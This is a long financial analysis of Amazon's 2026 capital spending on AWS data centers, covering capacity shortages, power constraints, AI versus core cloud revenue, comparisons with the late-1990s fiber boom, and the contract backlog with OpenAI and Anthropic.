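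Weak advertising matters to the AI plan because Amazon's stores and advertising help pay for its data centers. Together they earned $10.3 billion of operating income in the third quarter. Emily Collins, a research director at the market research firm Forrester, wrote in a note quoted by MarketWatch that it was an open question how much AI agents would change where shoppers discover products, and therefore where advertising can influence them. If shoppers use agents to buy things, fewer people will see Amazon's ads. An investor could be confident about AWS and still worry about how Amazon will fund it.

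Spending was also less steady than the unchanged forecast suggested. Wheatley puts third-quarter capex at $77.3 billion, by a slightly broader measure than Amazon's cash capex. That was about a third more than the $58.7 billion analysts had expected. On the same day, Jassy promised to spend still more in 2027. Investors had also faced higher spending in July, but it came with better AWS results than they had expected, whereas in October the businesses that help pay for the spending had disappointing results.

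### The fall in AI shares

The October 30 sell-off cut the value of Nasdaq 100 companies by more than $1 trillion. Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes the sell-off partly to AI spending and partly to a poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel. Intel's shares fell by more than a quarter, according to APA's *US-Börsen tiefrot* (2026).

The Nasdaq Composite then dropped 5.5 percent on November 5, leaving it about 12 percent below its October record, The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. The main index of chip shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to the financial site 24/7 Wall St. The Nasdaq Composite fell again on December 4 to 24,187, Xinhua reported, about 5 percent below its close on October 30.

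These falls are poor evidence about Amazon's plan in particular, because investors had two opposite worries. One was that companies were spending too much to earn it back. The other was that spending would slow, partly because the Democrats had won the midterms and might restrict data centers. A slowdown would hurt chipmakers, whose sales come from the cloud companies' capital spending, but Amazon would keep more of its cash. If its rivals also slowed down, Amazon might be able to charge more for the capacity it already had.

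### The fiber boom

Doubters often compare AI data centers with the fiber-optic networks of the late 1990s. Telecom companies borrowed heavily to lay cable for the growing internet. Digging the trench cost far more than the glass, so they put in many more strands than they needed. Meanwhile, engineers were learning to send more colors of light down each strand, which multiplied the capacity of cable already in the ground. Internet traffic kept growing, but the price of carrying it collapsed. Global Crossing and WorldCom, two of the biggest network companies, went bankrupt in 2002.

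The telecom boom is the best historical support for the doubters, because the builders were right about the internet and their shareholders still lost nearly everything. As in that boom, many AI companies are building for the same customers and borrowing to do it. Thoelcke (2026) reports in *Wall Street's AI Borrowing Binge Looks Like the Telecom Boom* that AI borrowing has risen fivefold since 2023, and points out that lenders were first in line for repayment when the telecom boom ended.

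Sellers also financed some of their own customers. Selland (2026), in *Bubbles and Back Rooms*, recalls visiting a struggling town in upstate New York near the end of the dot-com boom. A room behind a closed Woolworths store was full of new telecom equipment, which the manufacturer, Nortel, had supplied essentially on credit. Nortel could count such deals as demand even when the buyer had little money. Selland sees something similar in the circular financing around Nvidia. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic, which has promised to buy cloud services from Amazon.

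AI companies could also get more capacity from existing equipment, as telecom companies did when they sent extra colors of light through the same fiber. Meta told investors in October that it expected to make its Muse AI more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. If other developers did the same, existing data centers could handle several times as many requests. Prices would fall, and cloud companies would need far more use to fill the new buildings.

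The biggest difference from the fiber companies is that AWS sells much of its capacity before installing it. Its backlog had reached $578 billion by October, and Jassy said customers were "gobbling" up new capacity almost as fast as AWS could add it. Much of the fiber lay unused for years. Advance sales greatly reduce the risk of empty data centers, provided the customers can pay. Amazon also has other businesses to fall back on, which most of the fiber companies did not, and it can wait to order servers until a building is nearly ready.

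Amazon's position is worse in one respect, because unused fiber was still useful ten years later, whereas an AI chip would be long out of date. The buildings and power connections would keep more of their value, though perhaps for another owner. *What will an AI crash look like?* (Nandlall, 2026) suggests that a crash could leave investors with huge losses and let utilities and infrastructure funds buy the assets cheaply.

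### Analysts who support the plan, and what could settle the matter

Analysts at the investment bank William Blair wrote in July that "AWS growth continues to astound." They cited Amazon's track record and AWS's high profit margins, and expected investors to react better to the higher capital spending forecast than many feared, according to *Amazon's Andy Jassy sees a $1 trillion cloud* (Gerut, 2026). They were right about the share price, but that is much easier to predict than what the data centers will earn.

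After the October results, the brokerage Wedbush cut its target price for Amazon's shares from $310 to $298 but still recommended them (Garza, 2026, *Amazon.com (NASDAQ:AMZN) Stock Gets Price Target Trim from Wedbush*). The new target was 24 percent above that day's closing price. Jeffrey Favuzza, who works on the trading desk at Jefferies, called the fourth-quarter forecasts "light" but the outlook for AWS "a bright spot." Favuzza thought AWS could grow faster than Jassy predicted, especially once it starts selling Trainium chips to outside customers in late 2027.

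Jassy has answered the doubters by saying that Amazon can't choose when the opportunity comes. On the October call, he said it might be more convenient to spread the capital spending over 25 years, but that the world doesn't work that way. He added, "We can fund this plan."

Investors can also check Jassy's forecast that AWS will grow more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028, which would nearly double its annual sales. If growth falls well short of that while new data centers are opening, supporters of the spending would have reason to worry, particularly if AWS also has to cut its prices.

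Fast growth should reassure doubters such as Thill's clients, who wanted to see 40 percent. Investors worried about overbuilding should want more evidence, because sales also grew in the hypothetical example in which the companies made no money. They would need to see AWS maintain its prices and profit margins after its rivals' data centers open, and Amazon's free cash flow recover without a collapse in growth. AWS's operating margin fell from 39.4 percent in the second quarter to 38.7 percent in the third, a change too small to support either side's argument.

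Jassy's longer-term forecast, that AWS will reach $1 trillion in annual sales in five to ten years, is much harder to test. From its current run rate of $184 billion, AWS would have to grow about 40 percent a year to get there in five years, or about 18 percent a year in ten.

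## Whether more computing capacity brings more sales

Wood's first claim, that AWS sells more when it has more to sell, is true only during a shortage. If customers want more computing than AWS can supply, sales rise about as fast as AWS can install servers. Once everyone willing to pay the going price has enough, AWS has to either cut prices or leave servers idle.

AWS also has to decide about two years in advance how much to build. Suppose AWS can supply 100 units of computing in 2026 while customers want 130, and it starts building space for another 60 to open in 2028. If customers want 170 units in 2028, AWS can fill all the new space and sell 60 percent more than before. If they want only 140, a third of the new space stays empty. AWS was short of capacity in 2026 in both cases. A shortage in 2026 is therefore good evidence that capacity opening that year will sell, but much weaker evidence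 that capacity opening in 2028 will.

### Signs of a shortage

In his April letter, Jassy writes that AWS earns money from new capacity as fast as it can install it, and could grow faster with more. Two large customers had asked to buy all of AWS's Graviton capacity for 2026, but AWS turned them down because other customers needed it too. These requests for ordinary processors suggest that the shortage extends beyond AI chips.

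Amazon's AI chips were also scarce. By April, AWS had largely sold out of Trainium2, and customers had taken nearly all of Trainium3, which had started shipping at the beginning of the year. They had also reserved a significant part of Trainium4, which was about 18 months from being widely available.

In July, Jassy predicted that the shortage would probably last through 2027. Customers had already reserved most of the capacity AWS was adding for that year and "quite a bit" of 2028's, according to the transcript in StatementDog. *Amazon earnings preview* (Bishop, 2026) described AWS as "booked up" just before the October results. On the October call, Jassy said that Amazon could see its largest capacity deals as far ahead as 2029, Millward reports.

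All of this comes from Amazon, which has an interest in telling investors that customers are waiting. The company doesn't publish waiting times or how busy its machines are, so outsiders have to rely on indirect evidence, such as AWS's profit margin. In the second quarter of 2026, AWS's operating margin was 6.5 percentage points higher than a year earlier, or 5.2 points without an accounting gain on energy contracts. If AWS had been cutting prices to fill new data centers, its margin would probably have fallen. Savings from cheaper chips of its own design may have offset some price cuts, but a rise this large would be unlikely if AWS had far more capacity than customers wanted.

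Stratechery's *Amazon Earnings, AWS and OpenAI, Did Amazon Solve Groceries?*, written in late 2025, notes that Amazon's big cloud competitors had also said repeatedly that demand exceeded supply. In 2026, CRN reported that Google Cloud's sales had grown 103 percent, so customers moving over from Google can't alone explain AWS's growth.

Some cloud companies also rent capacity from "neoclouds," smaller firms whose main business is renting out GPUs. Jassy said in October that a cloud company's operating margin is about 35 percentage points lower when it rents this way than when it leases a data center long term. He was criticizing competitors, so he may have exaggerated the gap. But if the figure is roughly right, companies would have little reason to rent from neoclouds unless they were short of machines themselves. Copie, the channel partner, describes the same shortage from the buyer's side.

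### How closely sales follow power

AWS added 3.9 gigawatts of power in 2025 and expects to double its total power capacity by the end of 2027. Jassy said in July that the company was still on schedule.

Doubling capacity in two years means growing it by about 41 percent a year. Jassy forecasts almost the same growth for AWS's sales, more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028. That sales growth would follow from the building plan if each new gigawatt brought in as much revenue as each existing one, although AWS would also need to keep adding power at a similar pace in 2028.

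AWS's power capacity doubled between 2022 and autumn 2025, according to CRN, but its sales grew by only about 65 percent, from $80 billion in 2022 to a run rate of $132 billion. If another doubling of power brought the same increase, sales would grow by about 28 percent a year, well short of Jassy's forecast.

Part of the gap may be a delay, because AWS can have power at a site before it fills the building with machines. Sales growth has since sped up, with AWS's run rate rising by 39 percent over the following year, close to the pace at which the company plans to add power. AI chips may also bring in more revenue per gigawatt than older equipment. Jassy's forecast depends on power and sales keeping their recent relationship rather than returning to the one from 2022 to 2025.

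The number of chips is a less useful guide. The rate at which Amazon adds AI chips has barely changed, while AWS's sales and Amazon's spending have risen quickly. Amazon (2026) said with its first-quarter results that it had "landed" more than 2.1 million AI chips over the previous 12 months, or about one every 15 seconds, compared with one every 14 seconds in the October figure. AWS can still add considerably more computing at that rate because newer chips do more work. Amazon estimates that Trainium3 offers 30 to 40 percent better performance for the price than Trainium2.

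### Which spending could have produced the 37 percent growth

CRN's September article presents AWS's 37 percent growth in the second quarter alongside the $220 billion plan. Most of that money cannot have contributed to the growth, because Amazon still had almost $124 billion of it left to spend when the quarter ended in June. It announced the $220 billion figure a month later. Some of the $96.3 billion it had already spent was for data centers that hadn't opened.

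The 37 percent figure compares April to June 2026 with the same months of 2025. New capacity could have added to it only if it went into service between July 2025 and June 2026. Jassy's lead times give a rough idea of when Amazon paid for that capacity.

| What Amazon bought | Time before it earns revenue | When Amazon would have started paying |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers | About two years | Mid-2023 to mid-2024 |
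| Servers and networking equipment | A few months | Early 2025 to early 2026 |

So the 2026 spending that could have helped sales went mainly to servers that Amazon bought early in the year and put into buildings that were already finished. Most of the other spending that could have helped came from earlier budgets. Amazon paid $57.2 billion for property and equipment across all its businesses in the first half of 2025 and $74.6 billion in the second, according to the cash-flow statement in Amazon (2026).

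Amazon has disclosed some of the capacity that this earlier money bought. In October 2025, it announced that it had launched Project Rainier, a cluster of nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips for building and running Anthropic's Claude models. It had also added 3.8 gigawatts of power over the previous 12 months and expected to add at least one more gigawatt by the end of the year. All of this came before Amazon announced the earlier, $200 billion version of its 2026 plan.

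The delay is also visible in the quarterly figures.

| Quarter of 2026 | Amazon's cash capex | AWS sales | Increase in AWS sales from previous quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 43.2 | 37.6 | About 2 |
| Second | 53.1 | 42.2 | 4.6 |
| Third | 75.9 | 46.0 | 3.8 |

*Billions of dollars.*

Amazon spent 43 percent more in the third quarter than in the second, but AWS added less revenue. Much of what the extra spending paid for wasn't yet in use, so the smaller increase doesn't show that the spending failed. For the same reason, the record revenue increase in the second quarter is weak evidence of whether the 2026 plan will succeed.

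On the July call, Justin Post, an analyst at Bank of America, asked Jassy whether AWS's growth had accelerated because a lot of new capacity had come online. Jassy agreed that AWS was adding a great deal of capacity but said there were "a lot of other reasons," including AWS's range of services, its security, and companies moving out of their own data centers.

These reasons explain why customers want AWS, but they could raise sales only if AWS had spare capacity. That capacity could have come from new data centers, services that weren't short of it, or better use of existing machines. Olsavsky, the chief financial officer, said on the same call that AWS had benefited "quite a bit" from "capacity optimization" during the quarter. Software that fits more customers' work onto each server lets AWS sell more without buying more servers.

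The growth in the second quarter is therefore reasonable evidence that customers bought the capacity Amazon paid for from 2023 to 2025. But Amazon's budgets were much smaller then, and AWS will have to sell most of the capacity from the 2026 plan in 2027 and 2028, when its competitors will also be opening new data centers.

### Chips and sites on order

Amazon has announced several large orders and building projects. Only part of their cost falls within the $220 billion plan.

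| Project | Size | Timing | Share of cost in the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GPUs announced by April | More than 1 million | Starting in 2026 | Some |
| Nvidia GPUs announced in August | 2 million | 2027–2028 | Little or none |
| Trainium capacity for OpenAI | About 2 gigawatts | Starting in 2027 | Probably early building costs |
| Trainium capacity for Anthropic | Up to 5 gigawatts | Current and future chips | Some |
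| Louisiana data centers | $18 billion | Not announced | Some |

Amazon said in April that it would deploy more than a million Nvidia GPUs "starting in 2026," without saying how many would arrive that year. Gibson (2026) reports in *AWS and Nvidia to deliver 2m more GPUs and AI infrastructure* that, under an August agreement, AWS and Nvidia plan to deploy another 2 million in 2027 and 2028. The agreement also includes 100,000 GPUs on secure AWS systems for US government work. Servers have a short lead time, so Amazon will probably pay for nearly all of the 2 million after 2026, though the cost of some that go into use early in 2027 could still count toward the 2026 total.

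Amir (2026), in *1.58-million-staff Amazon will soon have more Nvidia GPUs than employees*, puts the additional GPUs at more than 3 million before 2029, which matches the total of the two announcements. Over three years, that is about a million a year, fewer than half of the roughly 2.25 million AI chips that AWS would install in a year at its October pace. This is consistent with Amazon's statement in April that more than half of its recent AI chips were Trainium.

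The Trainium agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic cover up to 7 gigawatts. At its 2025 pace, AWS would need almost two years to add that much power, even if all the new capacity went to these two customers. Some of Anthropic's share may already be running, because its agreement covers current chips as well as future ones. Even so, the two companies could take up a large part of what AWS is building, so their ability to pay is important.

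Amazon announced a $12 billion investment in Louisiana in February 2026 and another $6 billion in August for a third data center campus there. Haranas adds these together as AWS's investment in the state "this year," but Amazon could spend a large part of the $18 billion in 2027 or later, depending on the schedule. Given the time construction takes, the campus announced in August is unlikely to earn anything before 2028.

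### Can AWS trust the waiting list?

Customers sometimes ask several suppliers for the same thing. An AI developer that needs 100,000 chips might ask AWS, Microsoft and Google for 100,000 each, in case two of them can't deliver. Together the three companies would see demand for 300,000 chips, but 200,000 of that would disappear once one of them filled the order. Two customers each asked for all of AWS's Graviton capacity, so their requests alone came to twice what it had. A customer that AWS turned down may since have found processors elsewhere.

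This is a serious problem for informal requests but a smaller one for signed contracts, which require customers to pay even if they find another supplier. Jassy's remarks about 2027 mostly concern capacity that customers have reserved. On the July call, he said that signed deals tend to make up a large part of AWS's demand, but that some customers buy on demand, without a contract. Those customers can leave as soon as they need less or find a better price.

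A shortage can also lead customers to rent more than they need. A company that expects to wait six months for more servers has good reason to keep the ones it has, even if it barely uses them. AWS gets paid for those servers and would count them as sold. But once new data centers open and customers no longer fear a wait, they could give some servers back, so demand would fall just as supply grew.

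AWS may have a waiting list because its market is large, or because it charges too little. Customers who signed contracts before memory became expensive may be getting computing for less than it would cost today, and would want more of it. AWS could shorten the list by raising prices on new contracts, though it would lose some of the demand.

AWS's high margins are a partial answer to this, since they mean customers pay well above its reported costs. AWS could lower its prices somewhat and still make money, although the costs of its newest data centers will appear in its accounts only gradually.

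Usage of AI can also grow much faster than spending on it. In the third quarter, Bedrock processed nearly 17 times as many tokens, the pieces of text that AI models read and write, as a year earlier, while Fortune 500 companies' spending on Bedrock rose nearly sevenfold. The two figures cover different groups of customers, so they can't be used to calculate a price per token, but they are consistent with a falling one. If it is falling, AWS might keep all its machines busy while earning less from each one.

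### What can stop money from becoming capacity

Amazon's spending can also buy less capacity than planned. For example, Amazon added $20 billion to its budget to cover higher component prices. Other obstacles can delay a data center or put it out of use.

Electricity has been the main obstacle. Jassy said in October 2025 that power was AWS's bottleneck and that chips might be next, according to VectorShift's summary of the call. RBN Energy (2026) still describes securing electricity as a key challenge for companies building data centers. A finished building full of servers earns nothing until it has power, and the servers age in the meantime.

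Amazon tries to reduce this risk by signing energy contracts for existing and future operations. In the second quarter of 2026, it recorded a gain of about $600 million as some of these contracts became more valuable, most likely because expected electricity prices had risen above what Amazon had agreed to pay. If so, the contracts are protecting Amazon from rising prices, but power for sites without them is becoming more expensive.

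Amazon's plan to sell Trainium chips for use outside AWS also makes more sense if Amazon is short of power or buildings. Jassy attributes the plan to strong demand for the chips. If AWS lacked only chips, it would have good reason to keep them all. A chip in another company's data center uses none of Amazon's power or space, so selling it could bring in revenue even if AWS couldn't run it itself.

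People who live near a proposed site and worry about noise, water or their electricity bills can also slow construction, and local officials can delay or refuse permits. CRN reported in 2026 that US data center capacity was set to double despite local concerns, which suggests that opposition has so far affected where and when companies build more than how much. But if a dispute holds up a half-finished building for a year, Amazon has already spent much of the money and has to wait another year for any revenue. Amazon says its data centers are more than seven times as water-efficient as the industry average, but that won't satisfy neighbors whose main concern is electricity.

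Iranian strikes hit AWS data centers in the Middle East, and CRN reported in 2026 that the company had been unable to restore them. AWS's total sales continued to grow quickly despite the damage. But if Amazon replaces those data centers, the cost will count as capital spending but will only restore capacity AWS had before. Customers may also want copies of their data and applications in a second region, in case the first comes under attack. AWS would then sell more, but it would also need more machines to do the same work.

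## Whether AI customers also buy more ordinary cloud services

Wood's second claim is that customers who use more AI also use more of AWS's core services, which leads them to use still more AI. This claim is harder to check than his first because Amazon reports AWS's sales as a single total. But Amazon has given AI run rates for the first and second quarters of 2026, and subtracting AI sales from the total gives a rough figure for core sales.

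### AWS sales and AI sales

| Quarter | AWS sales | Growth from a year earlier | Increase from previous quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 33.0 | 20.2% | About 2 |
| Q4 2025 | About 35.5 | 24% | About 2.5 |
| Q1 2026 | 37.6 | 28% | About 2 |
| Q2 2026 | 42.2 | 36.7% | 4.6 |
| Q3 2026 | 46.0 | 39.3% | 3.8 |

*Billions of dollars.*

The first row comes from Amazon (2025), and the fourth-quarter figure is a quarter of the $142 billion annual run rate Amazon later reported. AWS's growth rate nearly doubled over the year. By the end it was the highest in nearly five years, according to *AWS growth hits 39%, its fastest in nearly five years* (Bishop, 2026). The jump in the second quarter of 2026 was about 80 percent larger than the largest previous quarterly increase.

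AI made up about 10 percent of AWS's revenue run rate in the first quarter of 2026 (more than $15 billion) and about 15 percent in the second (more than $25 billion).

In July, Amazon also reported a run rate of more than $25 billion for its chip business, but this is a different measure that happens to have the same value. It includes Graviton, which mostly does ordinary computing, and leaves out the Nvidia GPUs that bring in much of AWS's AI revenue. Its growth is also hard to interpret because Amazon changed what it counted. The February figure of more than $10 billion covered Trainium and Graviton, while the April figure of more than $20 billion also included Nitro, the chips that handle networking and security inside AWS's servers.

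### Core growth in the second quarter

Between the first and second quarters, the annual run rate of AWS's AI sales rose by about $10 billion, or $2.5 billion a quarter. AWS's total quarterly sales rose by $4.6 billion, so AI accounted for more than half of the increase and core services for the other $2.1 billion.

Even if AI had caused all of that core growth, each additional dollar of AI sales would have added about 84 cents of core sales ($2.1 billion divided by $2.5 billion). But AWS's core business was growing long before the AI boom, so some of the $2.1 billion would have come anyway. How much AI could have added depends on how fast core sales would have grown without it.

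| Core growth without AI, per year | Core increase without AI in the quarter | Increase left for AI to explain | Core sales per added AI dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | $2.1 billion | 84 cents |
| 10% | $0.8 billion | $1.3 billion | 51 cents |
| 15% | $1.2 billion | $0.9 billion | 36 cents |
| 20% | $1.6 billion | $0.5 billion | 21 cents |

The 15 percent row seems like a reasonable guess, since AWS was growing 18 percent a year in mid-2025 with AI included. On that assumption, each dollar of AI sales brought in roughly a third of a dollar of core sales. That would help AWS, but it is well below the 80 cents in the invented example used earlier to explain Wood's loop.

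These figures are rough because Amazon said "over" $15 billion and "over" $25 billion. Core sales rose by $1.16 for each additional dollar of AI revenue if the true run rates were $17 billion and $25.5 billion, but by 42 cents if they were $15 billion and $28 billion. The second case may be closer to the truth, because Jassy said "well over" $25 billion when answering a question later in the July call. AWS could also be counting as AI revenue some of the ordinary computing that agents use, which would make its core business look smaller than it is.

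Core sales did speed up, however, adding about as much in the second quarter as all of AWS, including AI, had added in the first. According to 鲍, Jassy said in October that revenue from core computing and from storage was growing at its fastest pace in years. So Wood is right that AI and core sales have been rising quickly together. But new data centers could have caused both increases by giving AWS more machines of every kind to rent out, even if neither type of demand affected the other.

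### Core growth over a year

One quarter may be too short to see the effect. A company that starts using AI in January might not need a larger database until the autumn, so core sales in one quarter may partly reflect AI spending from several quarters earlier.

Comparing the second quarter of 2026 with the same quarter of 2025 gives the effect more time to appear, but requires guessing how much AI revenue AWS had a year earlier. Amazon said only that AI revenue was growing by "triple-digit percentages," which means it at least doubled. AWS's total sales rose from about $30.9 billion to $42.2 billion.

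| How much AI revenue grew | AI run rate a year earlier | Core growth over the year | Core increase per added AI dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled | $12.5 billion | Just under 30% | $2.63 |
| Tripled | $8.3 billion | 25% | $1.72 |
| Rose fivefold | $5 billion | 21% | $1.27 |
| Grew from almost nothing | Near zero | 16% | 81 cents |

Core sales therefore grew between about 16 percent and just under 30 percent. The bottom of that range is unlikely, because AWS was already selling a lot of AI computing in 2025. Trainium2 alone was a multibillion-dollar business by that autumn.

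The last column again shows the most that AI could have contributed, assuming it caused all of the core growth. Over a year, that maximum could be well above 84 cents, so the one-quarter figure is a poor guide to the long-run effect if customers take time to expand their core services. But the annual figures also include more growth that would have happened anyway. If core sales would have grown 15 percent without AI, and AI revenue tripled, AI could account for about $2.8 billion of the core increase, or 68 cents for each added AI dollar.

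AI may well have brought AWS several billion dollars a year in additional core sales. These totals can't show that it did, because they would be the same if something else had caused core services to grow.

### Evidence from individual services

Jassy's explanation on the July call was that two kinds of AI work run mostly on CPUs. One is agents' use of software tools. The other is reinforcement learning, which trains a model by letting it try a task and rewarding good results.

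For example, a developer teaching a model to fix software might give it a program with a known bug. The model runs on an AI chip and writes a possible fix. A CPU then runs the changed program to test the fix. If it works, the training system adjusts the model to make similar answers more likely. A developer may repeat this millions of times with different bugs, and each attempt needs a CPU. AI also needs storage for its data, and it needs vector databases, which help a model find passages with similar meanings even when the words differ.

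Demand for Graviton fits this explanation. Customers' revenue commitments for the chip nearly tripled between the first and second quarters, and by the third they were more than 20 times what they had been a year earlier. Even after AWS released Graviton5, the backlog of orders for the previous generation doubled in a quarter. But commitments are promises of future spending, and a few very large contracts can multiply them even if few customers sign.

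Meta's agreement to use tens of millions of Graviton cores may account for a large part of that growth. Amazon gave no price or timetable when it announced the agreement with its first-quarter results. The agreement also doesn't fit Wood's argument well, because Meta does much of its AI work in its own data centers. AWS can sell Meta CPUs without selling it the AI computing that created the need for them. Some of the core growth in the tables above could therefore come from AI that customers run elsewhere rather than from AWS's own AI sales.

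Customers spent 170 percent more on Bedrock in the first quarter of 2026 than in the previous quarter. In the second quarter, they spent more than in all earlier quarters combined, which implies growth of at least 37 percent from the first. Hundreds of thousands of customers now use Bedrock, and AWS added more of them in six months than in the service's first two years. Millward reports that Jassy thinks Bedrock could become as large as EC2, AWS's main service for renting computers.

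Growth in Bedrock sales is good evidence that customers want AI from AWS. But because Bedrock is an AI service, its sales give little indication of whether those customers also buy more storage or ordinary computing.

AgentCore comes closer to the link Wood describes. It gives an agent a secure place to run, a memory, an identity it can use to act for someone, and connections to tools and data. AWS made it generally available in autumn 2025. By the following spring, customers were at times using it to deploy an agent every 10 seconds. In the third quarter of 2026, they deployed twice as many agents as in the previous three quarters combined.

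Many of those agents presumably use core services, but Amazon hasn't said how much they use. An agent that handles a bank's customer service calls all day counts as one deployment, and so does one that an employee tries for an afternoon and abandons, even though the first uses far more computing.

Lambda, the service for running code without managing a server, passed a run rate of $1 billion in the third quarter. Agents could well be using more of it, and in the second quarter AWS introduced a version that can keep an agent's work going for up to eight hours. But $1 billion is about half a percent of AWS's run rate, and without an earlier figure, it isn't clear how fast Lambda has grown or how much of the growth came from agents.

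AWS has also redesigned some services to handle what agents produce. It built a new system for searching logs, which are records of software activity, because agents were generating so many of them. This suggests that AWS engineers see agents using core services heavily. But customers can keep up to three times as much log data in the new system without paying AWS more.

### Other reasons for core growth

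#### AI developers may be buying most of the CPUs

Companies that build models do most of the reinforcement learning. Jassy said on the July call that AI labs are using "gobs and gobs of compute." If the labs and a few other large AI companies account for most of the new CPU demand, AI is raising core sales mainly through a small group of customers.

That would make Wood's claim partly right but much less reassuring. An ordinary retailer or hospital that adopts AI might not need many more core services. AWS's CPU sales would depend on the same companies as its AI chip sales, and both could fall at the same time. Jassy said in October that inference now brings in well over half of AWS's AI revenue, but inference includes the computing a lab uses to run its chatbot on AWS, so the figure doesn't show who the customers are.

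#### Companies may be moving to the cloud because hardware is expensive

A company with aging servers can replace them or rent computing from AWS. Higher memory prices make replacements more expensive, so more companies may rent. Duane Barnes, president of the channel partner RapidScale, told CRN that his business had seen more demand for cloud migration as customers dealt with rising prices for memory, servers and storage, according to Millward's July article.

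Building AI data centers has contributed to the memory shortage, so AI could be increasing AWS's core sales even among companies that don't use AI. But this effect could fade when memory becomes cheaper. Some of the growth in core sales may also come from higher prices on new contracts rather than more use.

Many companies were planning to move to the cloud regardless of AI. Jassy estimates that 85 percent of the world's IT spending still goes to systems on companies' own premises, and he expects most of it to shift to the cloud over the next 10 to 20 years. When he explained core growth to analysts in July, he mentioned these moves before he mentioned AI's need for CPUs.

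AI can also make it easier for customers to move to the cloud. AWS Transform uses AI agents to help them convert old software, and Amazon estimated in October 2025 that it had saved 700,000 hours of manual work that year. In this case AI leads to sales of ordinary cloud services, mostly by removing an obstacle to moving. Once the software has moved, the customer pays for storage and computing whether or not it uses AI again.

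#### Fast-growing companies may adopt AI first

Olsavsky said in July that AWS sees "a strong linkage between AI spend and core growth." This could be because AI leads customers to use more core services, or because companies that are already growing quickly tend to adopt AI earlier.

Suppose AWS found that core spending rose 40 percent a year among customers that used AI and 15 percent among those that didn't. If the first group's core spending had already been growing 35 percent a year before it adopted AI, then AI might account for only about 5 of the 25 percentage points between them. The rest would come from existing differences between the two groups of customers.

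Uber's AI and core spending, for example, could rise together for this reason. Uber uses Graviton to match riders with drivers and Trainium to train models that improve the service. More rides would increase its need for both, even if using one didn't lead it to buy more of the other.

### Growth at Google and Microsoft

By Wood's argument, AWS should have an advantage over smaller rivals because it already holds more of customers' applications and data. If customers strongly prefer to run AI near them, AWS should win an especially large share of new AI business, which should then increase its sales of ordinary cloud services.

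So far, the growth of Amazon's rivals gives little support to this idea. Fortune reported that in mid-2025 AWS was growing 18 percent a year, compared with 34 percent for Microsoft's Azure and 32 percent for Google Cloud. That autumn, AWS grew 20 percent, Azure 40 percent and Google Cloud 34 percent, according to Constellation Research's *AWS Q3 revenue growth accelerates to 20%, best growth since 2022*. A year later, AWS's growth had reached 39 percent, but CRN reported 103 percent growth at Google Cloud. Microsoft also reported strong cloud growth in October 2026.

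Smaller companies can grow by a larger percentage while adding fewer dollars. In mid-2025, Azure had about two-thirds of AWS's revenue and Google Cloud had less than half. But Google Cloud's size no longer explains the difference in growth rates. Its sales were roughly $15 billion a quarter in autumn 2025, so doubling them would add more than the $13.0 billion that AWS added over the following year.

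This comparison is mainly evidence against the second half of Wood's loop, in which having data and applications in AWS leads customers to use more AI there. It is weaker evidence against the first half, in which using AI leads customers to buy more core services, because AI could be increasing core sales at all three companies. Google's growth may be partly due to this effect.

Google may also have grown faster because it had more capacity ready or because customers particularly wanted its AI chips, called TPUs. AWS was short of capacity throughout 2026, so customers wanted to buy more than it could sell. A company that sells more AI relative to its core services will also grow faster in total during an AI boom, even if its core business grows more slowly. A fairer test would compare the three companies' growth in core services alone.

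Customers can also combine clouds. Scott Morrell, whose company Centroid Systems is a longtime Oracle channel partner, told CRN that about 40 percent of Centroid's new work involves running Oracle's cloud together with AWS or Azure. That arrangement gives AWS some of the business, but it also makes it easier for customers to keep data with one company and buy computing from another, which reduces what AWS gains from already holding their data.

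### Customer data that could settle it

AWS could test much of Wood's claim with its own billing records. It could match each customer that began spending heavily on AI in early 2026 with one that did not but was similar in size, industry and previous growth. If core spending then rose faster among the AI customers, that would be much better evidence than AWS's total sales. AWS would need to report AI developers separately and distinguish higher use from higher prices.

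The shortage of AI chips allows an even better test. Suppose two similar insurers ask for the same chips in March, and one gets them in April while the other waits until October. If the first insurer's core spending rises faster over the summer, AI is a likely cause, because both companies wanted it equally. With hundreds of such pairs, AWS could estimate the average effect, but it would have to check that it hadn't served its fastest-growing customers first.

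To test whether having data in AWS also leads companies to buy its AI services, AWS could study companies that moved their data there for reasons unrelated to AI, such as an expiring data center lease. If those companies then spent more on AWS's AI services than similar companies that moved later, having data in AWS would probably be part of the reason.

AWS hasn't published comparisons like these alongside its quarterly results. Olsavsky gave no figures for the link he described in July, though he expects it to strengthen as more customers put AI into everyday use. Each quarter, Amazon could publish its exact AI revenue and the growth of core sales excluding its 10 largest customers, which would help investors without revealing anything about individual customers. If core sales to everyone else were growing almost as fast as total core sales, a handful of AI companies could not account for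 most of the increase.

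## Who has promised to pay for the capacity

At the end of September 2026, customers had signed contracts for $578 billion of services that Amazon had yet to deliver, most of them from AWS. This backlog is the best support for Wood's claim that AWS has "a direct line of sight" into demand. But OpenAI and Anthropic may account for more than two-fifths of it. Amazon has invested in both companies, so they could pay for some of these services with money that came from Amazon.

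### What counts as backlog

According to Amazon's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the first quarter, the backlog includes only contracts with original terms of more than a year. Customers who rent servers by the hour add nothing to the backlog, however much they spend.

The backlog was $364 billion at the end of March, $496 billion at the end of June (Fortune, 2026) and $578 billion at the end of September. 鲍 reports that the September figure was at least double that of a year earlier.

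In March, the contracts had an average of 5.5 years left, weighted by contract size. If customers spent the $578 billion evenly over that period, AWS would receive about $105 billion a year. Jassy's growth forecast would take AWS's annual sales to about $340 billion in 2028, so the backlog would cover less than a third of that year's sales. The rest would have to come from renewals, new contracts and customers who pay as they go. Actual spending won't be even, and Anthropic's ten-year contract has probably lengthened the average since March, but the contracts AWS has already signed still wouldn't cover most of its 2028 sales.

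Customers may also be able to postpone some of their spending. Amazon warns in the same filing that the amount and timing of its revenue will depend on "customer usage and our performance," and that revenue can arrive after a contract's original end date. A customer that promised to spend $1 billion over five years might take six. The backlog includes everything AWS hasn't delivered, so it would then shrink more slowly than planned, and it can stay large because customers are spending late.

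Customers have paid for little of the capacity in advance. Amazon held about $25 billion of advance payments in March, including Prime membership fees.

### The OpenAI and Anthropic contracts

| Contract | Amount | Length | When it probably entered the backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, original | $38 billion | Several years | 2025 |
| OpenAI, expansion | $100 billion | 8 years | First quarter of 2026 |
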